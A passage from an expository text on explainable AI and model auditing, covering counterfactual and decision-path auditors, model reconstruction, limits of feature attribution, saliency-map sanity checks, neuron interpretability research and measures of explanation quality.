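The same query also reveals the whole model, because a known point on the boundary and a direction perpendicular to it fix the boundary completely. Yadav and colleagues nevertheless describe their auditor as learning only part of the model, since it can ignore b. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, confirm that one closest counterfactual is enough to reconstruct a linear classifier. A company that keeps its model secret would therefore reveal it with the first answer. Yadav and colleagues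 suggest that this could be resolved with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it.

The theorem also assumes that the data scientist measures "closest" by straight-line distance. Some explainers instead add up the sizes of the changes, which favours counterfactuals that alter few features. In the example, the closest point would then be (0.5, 5, 0), because feature 1 moves the total twice as fast as feature 3. An auditor interested in feature 3 would see no change in it and wrongly clear it.

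Yes-or-no features cause a similar problem, because the proof assumes that every feature can take any value. Suppose an applicant from a listed district has 49 points. Slightly improving income, debt and years in the job would be enough to get the loan, and is a much smaller change than moving to another district. The closest realistic counterfactual therefore does not change the district, even though the district lowers this applicant's score by 20 points.

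A feature that changes in a closest counterfactual is more reliable evidence. Suppose the auditor restores that feature to its original value and keeps the other changes. The new point is closer to the original input than the counterfactual was, so the model must still give it the original answer; otherwise, the new point would have been the closest counterfactual. The new point and the counterfactual differ in one feature and get different answers, which makes them a responsive pair. This argument works for any kind of model, and the auditor can confirm the result by submitting the pair. Only the "no" verdict relies on the model being linear.

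### Anchors at their worst and in typical cases

Yadav and colleagues assume perfect anchors, whose regions contain no exceptions. Their auditor keeps track of which linear classifiers fit all the answers so far, and chooses each new input to rule out about half of those classifiers. It also samples extra points from each anchor and adds them to the evidence, since the anchor gives the model's answers there without further questions.

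Whether the extra points help depends on where the anchor lies. Suppose a model accepts every value of a single feature above some hidden cut-off. If it accepts 7, the auditor knows that the cut-off is below 7. An anchor from 7 to 20 would be correct but add no information, because any cut-off below 7 already implies that the model accepts those values. An anchor from 4 to 20 would show that the cut-off is below 4.

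With more features, the useless anchor is a ray from the origin through the input. (For simplicity, the proof sets b to zero.) Multiplying all the features by the same positive number never changes the sign of the total, so the ray rules out no classifier that the original answer hadn't already ruled out. In the worst case, therefore, anchors don't reduce the number of queries, which grows with the number of features just as it does without explanations. Strictly, an anchor should be a box rather than a ray, but a tiny box around the input is almost as uninformative. Tiny regions may be common in practice. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026), a paper on learning theory, supports an earlier finding that typical local explanations are accurate only in extremely small regions, whose size can shrink exponentially as features are added.

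In experiments reported in 2023, Yadav and colleagues tested more typical anchors. They trained linear classifiers on three public datasets: Adult (whether a person earns over $50,000 a year), Covertype (types of forest), and Credit Default (missed payments). They drew a box of fixed volume around each query and sampled up to 30 points from it. On Adult, the auditor reached a lower error with anchors than without them, using fewer than half as many queries.

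They measured error in the estimated weights, not in audit verdicts. They also kept only sampled points that shared the query's label, so every free example was correctly labeled. An anchor with the 95% precision that Ribeiro and colleagues used could mislabel one or two of every 30 examples, and a wrong label can make this kind of search discard the true model.

### Following the paths of a decision tree

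When the explanations are decision paths, the auditor answers yes if the feature of interest appears on the path. If not, the auditor picks one test on the path at random and changes the input so that it takes the other branch. If the changed input would follow a path the auditor has already seen, the auditor draws random inputs until one follows a new path. The auditor can compare inputs with the known paths without making any queries.

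In the lender's tree, the refused applicant's path was "income below £35,000, debt above £8,000". To look for a district rule, the auditor might raise the income. The next path would be "income above £35,000, home in a listed district", and the audit would end after two queries. If the auditor lowered the debt first, the second path would again include only income and debt, but every remaining path would include the district, so the audit would take at most three queries.

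Yadav and colleagues ran this search 1,000 times on each of ten trees trained on the same three datasets. They compared it with random testing that continued until it detected the sensitive feature. The table shows averages for eight of the trees.

| Dataset and feature | Depth | Nodes in tree | Nodes testing the feature | Queries with paths | Queries at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 9 | 188 | 3 | 11 | 248 |
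| | 12 | 552 | 18 | 9 | 299 |
| | 15 | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
| Covertype, wilderness area | 7 | 119 | 9 | 2 | 17 |
| | 15 | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit, sex | 9 | 234 | 3 | 17 | 176 |
| | 12 | 629 | 6 | 36 | 276 |
| | 15 | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |

Paths reduced the average number of queries about sixteenfold for the deepest Adult and Credit trees. The saving was smallest on Covertype, where random testing was already quick. Paths help because they reveal a test on the feature whenever an input reaches it, even if a different outcome would not have changed the model's answer. A random pair reveals the feature only when the answer changes.

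This advantage can also produce a false alarm. A tree may test gender at a node and then give the same answer on both branches, so gender appears on the path but has no effect. The proof that this auditor is correct treats every feature the tree uses as sensitive. A careful auditor would then test ordinary pairs that reach the suspicious node and check whether the tree's answer differs within any pair.

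All ten trees used the feature in question, so the experiment measures only how quickly the auditor correctly detects that use. To be certain that a tree does not use the feature, the auditor has to see every path, and a tree has about half as many paths as nodes. For a tree as large as the deepest one for Covertype, that means roughly 2,100 queries, compared with 598 for random pairs at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Seeing every path gives a stronger guarantee, however, because it excludes even a rule that affects one applicant in a million.

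### Why auditing can be easier than learning

All of these auditors resemble active learning, in which a program learns a classifier by choosing which examples to ask about instead of receiving them at random. Yadav and colleagues build on this resemblance to design a general auditor for any finite set of candidate models. It starts with all the candidates and removes those that conflict with an answer or an explanation. Before each question, it calculates how many candidates would remain after the least helpful reply to each possible input, and it submits the input that would leave the fewest.

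An auditor can stop asking questions once all the remaining candidate models lead to the same verdict, whereas a learner has to continue until it has identified the model. Suppose the auditor has narrowed 1,000 candidates to 30. These 30 disagree about many applicants, but none of them uses the district. The auditor can then conclude that the lender's model doesn't use the district, without knowing which of the 30 it is.

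Any method that learns a model exactly in T queries can also audit it in T queries, because the auditor can then calculate the score from the learned model. Research on copying models therefore sets upper limits on the number of queries needed to audit them. Yadav and colleagues prove that the general auditor is correct but report no experiment with it. The auditor has to consider every possible input, answer and explanation before each query, which would take too long for any large set of models.

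### Inexact explanations and richer models

Yadav and colleagues assume the data scientist is honest and only sketch how an auditor might catch false explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg address that problem.

Even an honest data scientist may be unable to supply exact explanations. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reviews proofs of how much computation such explanations require for different kinds of model. Dissanayake and Dutta note that practical tools usually return a counterfactual that is reasonably close but may not be the closest. In the worked example, a tool might return (0.41, 5.01, −0.2), which changes the model's answer. Because the second coordinate has moved slightly, the one-query auditor would declare feature 2 sensitive, although its weight is zero. The auditor could avoid this mistake by ignoring small changes,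 but might then miss a feature with a small weight.

Companies may also give counterfactuals only to people they refuse. If the model is linear, the auditor then only has to submit inputs until the model refuses one. If it refuses 20% of inputs, an auditor needs 14 randomly chosen inputs to have a 95% chance of at least one refusal.

Auditing a nonlinear model takes far more questions. Dissanayake and Dutta prove that the line from an input to its closest counterfactual is perpendicular to any smooth decision boundary. But on a curved boundary, the perpendicular direction varies. If a feature is the same in the input and the counterfactual, the auditor learns only that the feature has no influence at that point of the boundary. The auditor therefore needs counterfactuals all along the boundary.

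They studied models whose region of favourable decisions is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes, and found that the number of queries needed can grow quickly with the number of features. If an auditor approximates such a region with n random counterfactuals, the expected share of inputs that the approximation gets wrong shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d − 1)), where d is the number of features. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many queries with three features and 1,024 times as many with 21.

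For a common type of neural network, they divide the space of inputs into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each. One counterfactual in every cell that the boundary crosses is then enough to reconstruct it. The chance of success after n random queries is at least

1 − k(1 − v)^n,

where k is the number of such cells, and v is the smallest share of inputs whose counterfactual falls in any one of them. With 50 cells and a v of 1%, a 95% chance of success takes 688 queries. An auditor cannot easily plan with this formula, because Dissanayake and Dutta give no exact way to find k and v for a real network.

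In experiments on four datasets, copies of neural networks were trained using 400 queries and the counterfactuals for refused inputs. When the original network's architecture was known, the copies agreed with the originals on 94% to 99% of test inputs. That is accurate enough for someone who wants to steal a useful model, but not for an auditor who must decide whether to clear it, because a copy that agrees with the original 96% of the time could lack a rule that affects 1% of applicants.

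An auditor can exactly copy a decision tree or a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) first ask for the counterfactual closest to the centre of the input space. If the centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4), the model must have a threshold at 0.4 on the second feature. They split the space there and repeat the process in each part until no part contains a counterfactual. An auditor who only needs to know whether the model uses a particular feature could stop and answer yes at the first counterfactual that changes it.

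Answering "no" would require the complete copy. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the product of the numbers of thresholds on each feature, so five features with ten thresholds each could take on the order of 100,000 queries. The trees and forests tested in experiments needed far fewer. For single trees, the method used orders of magnitude fewer queries than the earlier exact method, and for forests the number of queries grew more slowly than the number of nodes. But the company would have to find the closest counterfactual within any region the auditor named, which is more than Yadav and colleagues assume it would provide.

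The remaining calculation can be hard even when the auditor has the whole model. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) studies models that add up the outputs of many trees. Earlier work had shown that deciding whether such a model has even one responsive pair is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Naik and colleagues estimate how many regions of the input space contain a responsive input. Their program, XCount, solved 1,552 of 3,194 test problems within half an hour each, compared with 721 for the best existing tool. A count of queries leaves out this computation, which the auditor must do after receiving the last answer.

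A more basic obstacle is that a feature attribution may not show whether a model responds to small changes in a feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines this problem. In a model with only one feature, income, the SHAP value is the output minus the average output. If an applicant's output and the average are both 10, the SHAP value is 0 whether the output is flat around that applicant's income or climbs steeply through 10 at that point.

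Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem affects every attribution method that, like SHAP, treats features separately when the model does and gives scores that add up to the model's output minus its average output. If the set of possible models is as rich as that of ordinary neural networks, no test based on one such attribution can guarantee better results than random guessing. The theorem does not cover linear models, which is one reason why results about them do not carry over to networks. As a more reliable alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly with altered inputs, much as the random-pair auditor does.

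### Comparing explanations between groups

Explanations can also make an audit more sensitive by exposing differences that don't show up in a model's outputs. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) starts from demographic parity, the condition that a model's outputs have the same distribution in every group. Suppose a lender's model gives everyone in one group +10 for income and −10 for years in the job, and everyone in another group the reverse. Every total is zero, so demographic parity holds, even though the two groups get their scores for opposite reasons.

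Mougan and colleagues propose a stricter condition called equal treatment, which requires the joint distribution of all features' Shapley values to be the same in every group. Shapley values add up to the output minus the average output, so groups with the same distribution of Shapley values must also have the same distribution of outputs. Equal treatment therefore guarantees demographic parity, but a model can satisfy demographic parity without equal treatment, as the lender's model does.

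To test a model for equal treatment, an auditor computes Shapley values for people whose group is known and trains a second model, the inspector, to predict the group from those values. The auditor then measures the inspector's AUC on people outside its training data. The AUC is the probability that the inspector ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing. If the AUC differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain, the audited model fails the test. The inspector's weights indicate which features are responsible.

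Mougan and colleagues show that the simpler approach of looking only at the Shapley value of the protected feature, such as race, can miss differences in outputs between groups. Suppose a feature takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, the model outputs that value, and the protected feature is its square. The model never uses the protected feature, so that feature's Shapley value is always zero. Yet one group gets outputs of −1 and 1, and the other gets −2 and 2.

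In the same example, the inspector that Mougan and colleagues used would miss the difference between the groups. It was a logistic regression, which can only use a weighted sum of the Shapley values. Both groups' values are symmetrical around zero, so any such sum would have an AUC of exactly 0.5. A high AUC is evidence against a model, but an AUC near 0.5 rules out only the differences that the chosen inspector could detect. This limit matters because the condition concerns all the Shapley values jointly, not each feature's values in isolation, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) stresses in a later account of the method.

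In their 2023 experiments on artificial data, the inspector's AUC rose as a feature that the model used became more closely tied to the protected group. When the model ignored that feature, the AUC stayed near 0.5, while inspectors that used the input data raised false alarms. The researchers also compared every pair of racial groups in US census data about income. Inspectors that used explanations had higher AUCs than those that used only outputs, and education contributed much more to the difference than hours worked.

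The name "equal treatment" overstates what the test can establish. A lender that scores everyone by the same rule, on income alone, fails the test whenever one group earns less than another. The AUC cannot show whether using income this way is unfair. The method also needs Shapley values and group membership for many people, so it does not reduce the number of queries. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) develops the method further but leaves its extension to other explanation techniques for future work.

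For language models, researchers have tried to reduce the number of queries without using explanations. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents BAFA, a method that chooses which texts to submit to a model to estimate a disparity between groups. One test used GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, to guess people's professions from about 50,000 biographies. The paper measured efficiency by the number of queries needed to bring the average error in the estimated disparity below 0.02 or 0.05. The actual disparity was a difference in AUC of about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor could have reported no disparity and still met the 0.05 limit.

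## The case for testing explanation methods before relying on them

Counterfactuals and decision paths save an auditor queries only if they are true, and Yadav and colleagues assumed they were. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that researchers who explain neural networks make this kind of assumption far too often. They examine two popular approaches, saliency maps and descriptions of what single neurons respond to. They consider intuition essential for understanding a network, but object that researchers had built on unverified intuitions and had sometimes reached misleading conclusions.

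### Explanations that nothing could refute

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show that it is wrong. "This heatmap shows what the network looked at" is not falsifiable until someone says what would count against it. Lapuschkin and colleagues claimed that the horse classifier relied on the source tag in the pictures, and they tested this by removing the tag. If the classifier's decision had stayed the same, they would have had to give up the claim.

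Testing an explanation method matters most when its explanations look plausible. People will probably investigate a heatmap that highlights an empty patch of wall, but not one that highlights a cat's ears, even if the network ignores the ears.

Leavitt and Morcos use the bell curve to show how intuition from one dimension can fail in many. Values drawn from a one-dimensional bell curve cluster around its centre. In 10,000 dimensions, almost every draw lies about 100 units from the centre, because each coordinate adds about 1 to the squared distance, and practically none lies near it. This can mislead people who study neurons. Suppose the images that most excite a neuron look like random static. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal image may still return an even grey square, which is the centre of the distribution.

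They name five obstacles to better research. The main one is a lack of specific, falsifiable hypotheses that say what researchers should expect to see if the hypothesis is wrong. Vivid pictures make this worse because they make people feel they understand the network even when the pictures misrepresent it. Researchers also seldom verify that what a method measures matters to how the network works. They often look at examples instead of computing numbers, which lets them pick the examples that suit them and becomes impossible with large datasets, as Organization B found with its 100 million video frames. Finally, they run too few controlled experiments with the people the explanations are meant to help.

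### From a very weak hypothesis to a strong one

Leavitt and Morcos show how to improve a hypothesis, using an example about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one feature of the input, such as curves. The better versions of the hypothesis involve ablation, which means setting a neuron's output to zero and measuring the effect.

| Strength | Hypothesis | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
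| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of how the network functions | No result could refute it, because "foundation" has no definite meaning |
| Weak | If feature selectivity is important, the network will contain feature-selective neurons | A search could fail to find them, but finding them would not show that the network needs them |
| Average | If the network needs feature selectivity for its best test accuracy, ablating feature-selective neurons will lower accuracy | Predicts the effect of an intervention, but not its size or which inputs it will affect |
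| Strong | Ablating curve-selective neurons will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to each neuron's selectivity; if the network relies more on selectivity spread over several neurons, removing that shared signal will do more damage | Predicts where and how much accuracy will fall, and tests a rival explanation at the same time |

Suppose two neurons have activations of 4 and 2, and the network represents curves by a signal they share, 0.6 × the first + 0.8 × the second, which here equals 4. To remove this signal, a researcher subtracts 4 × 0.6 from the first activation and 4 × 0.8 from the second, which leaves 1.6 and −1.2. The signal is now zero, but the two neurons can still carry other information.

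The strong version is much harder to satisfy by accident. Ablating almost any neurons might lower accuracy somewhat, which would appear to support the average version. But if accuracy fell mainly on round objects, and fell most when the most selective neurons were ablated, the result would be hard to explain any other way.

Even so, the strong version cannot settle everything Leavitt and Morcos want it to. They write that it distinguishes whether selectivity is necessary from whether it is sufficient, but they also point out that ablation disturbs a network that has already learned to work with the neuron in place. Ablation cannot show whether the network had to learn selective neurons in the first place. Answering that requires changing how the network is trained.

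### Destroying what the model has learned

Leavitt and Morcos's most important evidence about saliency maps comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their reasoning was that an explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. The main test has four steps:

1. Compute saliency maps for a trained image classifier.
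2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the maps again.
3. Continue down through the network until all its weights are random. For Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, this took 17 stages.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new maps are to the originals.

They measured similarity in several ways. One was the rank correlation between the pixels' scores, which they calculated with and without the plus and minus signs. Another was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the pattern in each small patch of one image with that in the same patch of another. They also randomised one layer at a time and got similar results.

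Another test randomises the data. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. The network could only have memorised these images, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a saliency map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

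"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness, as a control. An edge detector uses no model and no training data, so its output cannot explain a classifier's decision. Yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, which shows how easily a person could mistake an outline of a bird for an explanation of why a network answered "bird".

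Plain gradients, the method of Simonyan and colleagues, passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation computes gradients but discards negative values at each step back through the network, which makes the maps cleaner. It failed, and its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, also failed.

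Two methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. The other, integrated gradients, does something similar with gradients gathered along a path from a blank image to the real one. After several stages of randomisation, a person could still make out the bird in both kinds of map. The rank correlation also stayed high when the researchers ignored signs, but when they included signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The bird's shape survives because both methods use the pixel values. In an image of a white digit on black, for example, the background pixels are zero, so multiplying them by any gradient gives zero, and the map shows the digit even if the gradients are random.

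Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why gradients can trace edges. They considered a network with a single filter, a 3 by 3 grid of weights that slides over the image and is active wherever its weighted sum of the pixels is positive. The network's output is the total of these positive sums, and its gradient at a pixel is

Σ a × w,

where w stands for the nine weights, and a is 1 if the filter is active at the corresponding neighbouring position and 0 if it is not. In an even area of the image, the filter is active at all nine positions or at none, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. At an edge it is active at some positions only, and the gradient is different. The edge therefore appears in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

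A method that fails these tests is unsuitable for any task that depends on what the model has learned, such as debugging it. Passing shows only that the maps depend on the model in some way, and they could still highlight the wrong pixels. Grad-CAM passed, which removes one objection to the heatmaps in the leukaemia audit but does not show that they were right.

Leavitt and Morcos add requirements from other research. A feature that the network ignores should get a score of zero, and two networks that always give the same outputs should get the same maps. Many saliency methods violate one or both. Some maps also change when researchers transform the inputs in ways that don't affect the network's predictions.

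### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, agree that an explanation must depend on the model, but they dispute the conclusion about guided backpropagation. Each digit image shows only a digit. A correct map for the trained network would highlight the digit, and a map for a random network might too, because even random filters respond to shapes. The two maps could therefore be alike even if the method works perfectly. The task is a confounder, a common cause that distorts a comparison, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researchers use to test the maps.

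They therefore designed tasks in which a correct map would look different from a random network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify what was added and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. In the most realistic task, they placed two photographs side by side, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the one that belonged to a chosen group of five classes.

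Guided backpropagation passed the tests on all of these tasks. For the network trained on pairs, its map highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon, while the map for a random network covered both. Plain gradients did equally well, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer one method over the other. Their evidence consists of example maps for readers to compare by eye, without the numbers that Leavitt and Morcos recommend, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation always ignores the model.

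*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse classifier's heatmaps, do badly in tests that randomise the network, but clearly beat plain gradients in tests that blur parts of the image and check whether the network's output changes as the heatmaps predict.

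Part of the conflict comes from how the randomisation test measures similarity. One factor in the SSIM formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in a patch of each map, σ_AB is their covariance (how far the scores rise and fall together), and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8, the factor is about 0.8. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and so, nearly, is the factor. Low similarity counts as a good result in this test, so an "explainer" that ignored the network and drew random static would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which helps to explain their good scores. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also suggests that random weights may make a network's gradients noisier.

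The procedure is also flawed because randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact at first. Binder and colleagues write the network as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower part and g is the randomised upper part. If φ does not respond to a pixel, no information about that pixel reaches g, so a true explanation must score it zero both before and after the randomisation. In one experiment, they randomised everything above the twelfth layer of a network, and the surface of a lake and an area of grass that were irrelevant in the original maps stayed irrelevant. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may barely alter the output, in which case a true explanation should barely change either.

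These objections make the tests unsuitable for ranking explainers, because a very low similarity score may be due to noise and a high one may reflect something that did stay the same. The objections do less to weaken the original warning about pictures of single objects. If guided backpropagation gives the same map for a trained and a random network, an auditor cannot use that map to find out what the network learned in training, whether the cause is the method or the task.

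### What single neurons reveal

Saliency maps concern one decision at a time, but other researchers try to explain how a network works in general by studying what its individual neurons respond to. Leavitt and Morcos mention a well-known example, a neuron that responded to the sentiment of a text although the network had learned only to predict text. They object that people readily assume such a neuron is responsible for a specific part of the network's behaviour. When other researchers ablated the sentiment neuron, the network remained almost as good at detecting sentiment.

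Much of their evidence concerns class selectivity, a measure of how much a neuron's responses differ between classes such as "cat" and "car". Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks with more selective neurons did not do better on new images, and sometimes did worse. Ablation studies by others gave conflicting results. Results from removing several neurons at a time suggested that selectivity helps slightly. In language models, removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones. Ablation results are hard to interpret partly because neurons can be redundant. If ten neurons carry the same signal, removing any one of them may have no effect, even though the signal is essential.

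Leavitt and Morcos avoided the limits of ablation by changing how they trained networks. During training, a network adjusts its weights to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. They added a penalty for class selectivity to the loss, so that the network would learn its task with less selective neurons. The networks still did their task largely as well, and some became more accurate. In a follow-up study, less selective networks were also more robust to corrupted images. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity may be misleading, and that researchers should pay more attention to signals spread over many neurons.

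This is good evidence that networks do not need class-selective neurons, but it does not show that neurons are impossible to interpret. A neuron that detects curves may have low class selectivity because it responds to wheels, plates and faces, yet it still has a simple and useful description.

### New evidence for readable neurons

By the early 2020s, many researchers had given up on trying to interpret single neurons, for a different reason. Some neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. The most famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

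In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata had helped to find the circuit that introduced superposition. According to MIT Technology Review, as summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sign of a neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

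The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as natural growth from a single starting point. But if any chain of associations counts as one job, almost any neuron would pass the test. The essay drew objections, and MIT Technology Review quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University calling the essay little more than a hunch.

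Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study from November, come much closer to what Leavitt and Morcos asked for. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in a related model, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model, given only a description, predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy. The comparison was with random text, which is easier to tell apart than text on a similar subject.
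- The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- Using the descriptions, models wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

A wrong description would probably fail at least one of these tests. Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied raised the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to their work, reports that across 23 open models, larger models tended to need a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same limit on the rise in loss, but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose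 from about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. An auditor would therefore have a great many neurons to read, even if each one is readable.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fires on two seemingly unrelated inputs, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, but it promotes the word "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent related concepts.

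Shone and Dunlap's findings agree with Leavitt and Morcos that one neuron is seldom responsible for a whole behaviour. But they count against Leavitt and Morcos's suggestion that researchers should turn their attention away from single neurons, since a signal can be spread over many neurons and still be readable in each. Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, the kind of experiment Leavitt and Morcos had called for.

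### The same tests for newer tools

Superposition led many researchers to study the output of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers then label each feature, often automatically, by looking at the inputs that activate it.

In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders much as others had tested saliency maps, by training them on language models with random weights. Automated scoring rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. These features may still describe the network correctly, because even a random network carries information about which word it has received, and a feature can respond to that word. But a high interpretability score cannot be evidence that a feature reflects something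 the model learned. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also casts doubt on the need for sparse autoencoders, by showing that a model's own neurons represent its computations just as sparsely.

In their May 2026 position paper, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues take up Leavitt and Morcos's argument. They want explanations to become part of model evaluation because two models can get the same test scores for very different reasons. They accept that heatmaps and similar pictures often help researchers form ideas without making any claim that an experiment could refute. They think causal methods, which change something inside a model and observe the effect, do better but reach only the weak to moderate part of the scale.

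Researchers have found three faults in causal methods. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours instead of only the intended one. The same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one. And several features can appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to decide which is the real cause. Features from sparse autoencoders also depend on the data researchers use to find them. In one case, a feature linked to refusing requests was found in chat conversations but did not carry over to ordinary web text.

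Their example of an ambiguous explanation involves translation into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" has to be masculine or feminine. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, a neuron that causes the model to choose the masculine form could be detecting doctors, which would be a bias, or men, which would not. Ablating the neuron on similar sentences cannot distinguish between these descriptions, because both predict the same result. Testing the neuron on a sentence about a woman who is a doctor would help, because only a neuron that detects doctors should respond to it. An auditor who relied on the ablation alone might report a nonexistent bias or miss a real one.

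Lee and colleagues rate four families of explanation methods on whether the methods' claims are falsifiable, are reproducible on different data, and predict how the model will behave in new situations.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

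The ratings are judgments, not measurements. Concept bottleneck models base their answers on concepts that experts choose, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray. An expert can correct a concept and see whether the answer improves, but experts have to choose new concepts for each task. Attention is the set of weights a language model uses to combine information from different words, and researchers often display it as a heatmap over the text. In probing, a researcher trains a simple classifier to predict some property, such as a person's gender, from a model's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may never use it.

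## How the quality of an explanation is measured

Lee and colleagues rated whole families of methods by judgment, but people need measurements to choose between two particular explainers or to decide whether one is good enough for an audit. *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations* (Jianlong Zhou, Gandomi and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the available measures and concluded that none can work for every explanation method.

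### Five properties, tested by people or by computation

Jianlong Zhou and colleagues divide the quality of an explanation into five properties. The first three in the table make an explanation easy to understand. The last two make up fidelity, also called faithfulness. The examples concern the lender that refused an applicant partly because their home was in a listed district.

| Property | Meaning | An explanation that lacks it |
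|---|---|---|
| Clarity | It has only one reading | "Your income and address affected the decision", which leaves open whether either counted against the applicant |
| Parsimony | It is simple and compact | A list of 200 factors |
| Broadness | It applies to many cases | A reason that holds for this applicant only |
| Completeness | It describes everything the model does | One that mentions income and debt but leaves out the district |
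| Soundness | It is true of the model | One that gives the district a contribution of zero |

Researchers can test explanations on people. In the most realistic studies, experts use the explanations in their own work, while in cheaper studies, lay people do a simplified task. Some researchers ask participants how much they trust the system or how satisfied they are. Others record how quickly and accurately participants decide, or measure their skin response and blood flow as signs of trust. Researchers can also compute measures without participants, for example by using the depth of a decision tree to estimate how hard it is to understand.

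People's reactions to an explanation mostly measure its plausibility. One common method compares the explanation with what people expected it to contain. If an expert marks five words in a film review as important and the explainer highlights five words, including three of the expert's, the overlap is 60%. But a true explanation can have a low overlap. For example, the heatmaps that exposed the horse classifier's reliance on a source tag would have had almost no overlap with a person's outline of the horse.

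Trust has a similar weakness as a measure, since people can trust a false explanation. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, recommend measuring appropriate trust, which is how well users tell a model's correct predictions from its wrong ones. They also looked for thresholds of acceptable quality in fifteen earlier surveys and found none. A researcher can therefore report that one explainer did better than another, but has no agreed standard for whether either is good enough.

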